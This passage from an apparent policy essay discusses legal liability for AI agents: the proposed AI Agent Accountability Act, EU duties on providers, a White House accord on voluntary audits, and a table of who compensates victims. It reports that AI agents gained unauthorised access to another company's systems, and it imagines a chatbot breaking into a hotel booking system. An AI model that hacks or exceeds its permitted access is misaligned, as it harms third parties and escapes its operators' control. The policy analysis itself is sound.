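A year after introducing the AI LEAD Act, Hawley turned to AI agents that break into computer systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley summarised his position as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

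Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley had announced the day before that he would propose making AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that he and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy had introduced a bill by 1 October.

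The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the main federal law against hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would face civil and criminal liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would face the same liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards.

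If the travel agency let its chatbot run freely on the internet and the chatbot broke into a hotel's booking system, the hotel could examine both companies' conduct. The model's developer could be liable for inadequate safeguards even if the agency had not known of the danger. The test for operators, such as the agency, depends on what they actually knew, so a small operator might be better off not asking what its agent can do. The test for developers avoids some of this problem because it also covers what they should have known.

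At the hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm encouraged Congress to go further and make AI developers strictly liable. He also warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, and Ernst said the United States must continue to innovate. Most of these bills face a similar objection, but it is weaker against a rule that requires reasonable safeguards than against one that makes a developer pay for every break-in.

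Some AI developers accept part of the idea. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, though Altman declined to attend the hearing. In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

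### Duties on providers alone

Lawmakers can also require providers to take precautions without deciding who will compensate victims, as the EU's AI Act does for general-purpose models. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these requirements on 2 August 2026, and it can demand information and impose fines. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that within weeks the Commission was asking companies about their safety practices.

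The United States has relied more on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, the day before the Senate hearing, AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". According to Roll Call, the accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and lists layers of controls and audits that companies should adopt.

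An audit can find a problem before it hurts anyone, and a single check of a model can benefit thousands of products. An outside auditor can examine training and testing that an integrator never sees. In Laufer and colleagues' simple game, a weak requirement on the finished product can backfire, but placing requirements only on the provider avoids this. However, the accord's audits will not raise safety if they only confirm what companies already do.

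They also don't cover the integrator's work. An auditor could approve the model in the travel chatbot without knowing that the agency had given it an e-mail tool and a page of outdated health rules. If the chatbot then harmed a customer, she would get no compensation under the accord. Senator Andy Kim said at the hearing that voluntary commitments were not enough and that outside input was needed to ensure they were more than "empty declarations".

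A bill by Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would replace part of this voluntary system with a legal duty. Developers of advanced AI would have to give the Energy Department information about their models for testing and approval before deployment, according to Reason (2025). This could stop a dangerous model even if its developer expected no lawsuits. Regulators would also have the difficult job of deciding how safe a general-purpose model must be without knowing all the products that integrators will build with it.

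### Who pays under each rule

The table covers cases where the rule applies to the harm and the victim can prove her case. For the proposals that have not become law, courts could interpret the details differently.

| Rule | Who pays the victim first | Who bears the cost in the end | If the integrator is insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | The integrator, or the provider if its model was defective | Depends on national law and the companies' contract | The provider pays everything if its model was defective; otherwise the victim bears the shortfall unless a compensation scheme covers it |
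| Dempsey's software standard | The company responsible for the flaw; nobody if the safe harbour applies | Usually the same company, subject to contract | The victim bears the shortfall unless the provider is also responsible |
| Negligence | Any company whose carelessness caused the harm | The careless companies, subject to contract | A careful provider owes nothing; a careless one owes the whole loss or its own share, depending on the state |
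| Ball's certification plan, for misuse | The person who misused the model, and perhaps the integrator | Usually the same parties | The victim bears the shortfall unless the provider loses its protection |
| RISE Act | The professional who used the AI | The professional or her insurer, unless a contract moves the cost | The professional still owes her client, but may recover less from the company that built the tool |
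| AI LEAD Act | The provider, if it is the developer; also the integrator if it is at fault or counts as a developer | Mainly the provider, unless an indemnity survives | The victim can still claim from the provider for harm the provider caused |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, for hacking | The operator or developer that fails its own test | Depends on fault and contract | The victim can still claim from a developer that lacked reasonable safeguards |
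| White House accord | Nobody, because it creates no right to compensation | Providers pay for their own controls and audits | The accord does not help the victim |
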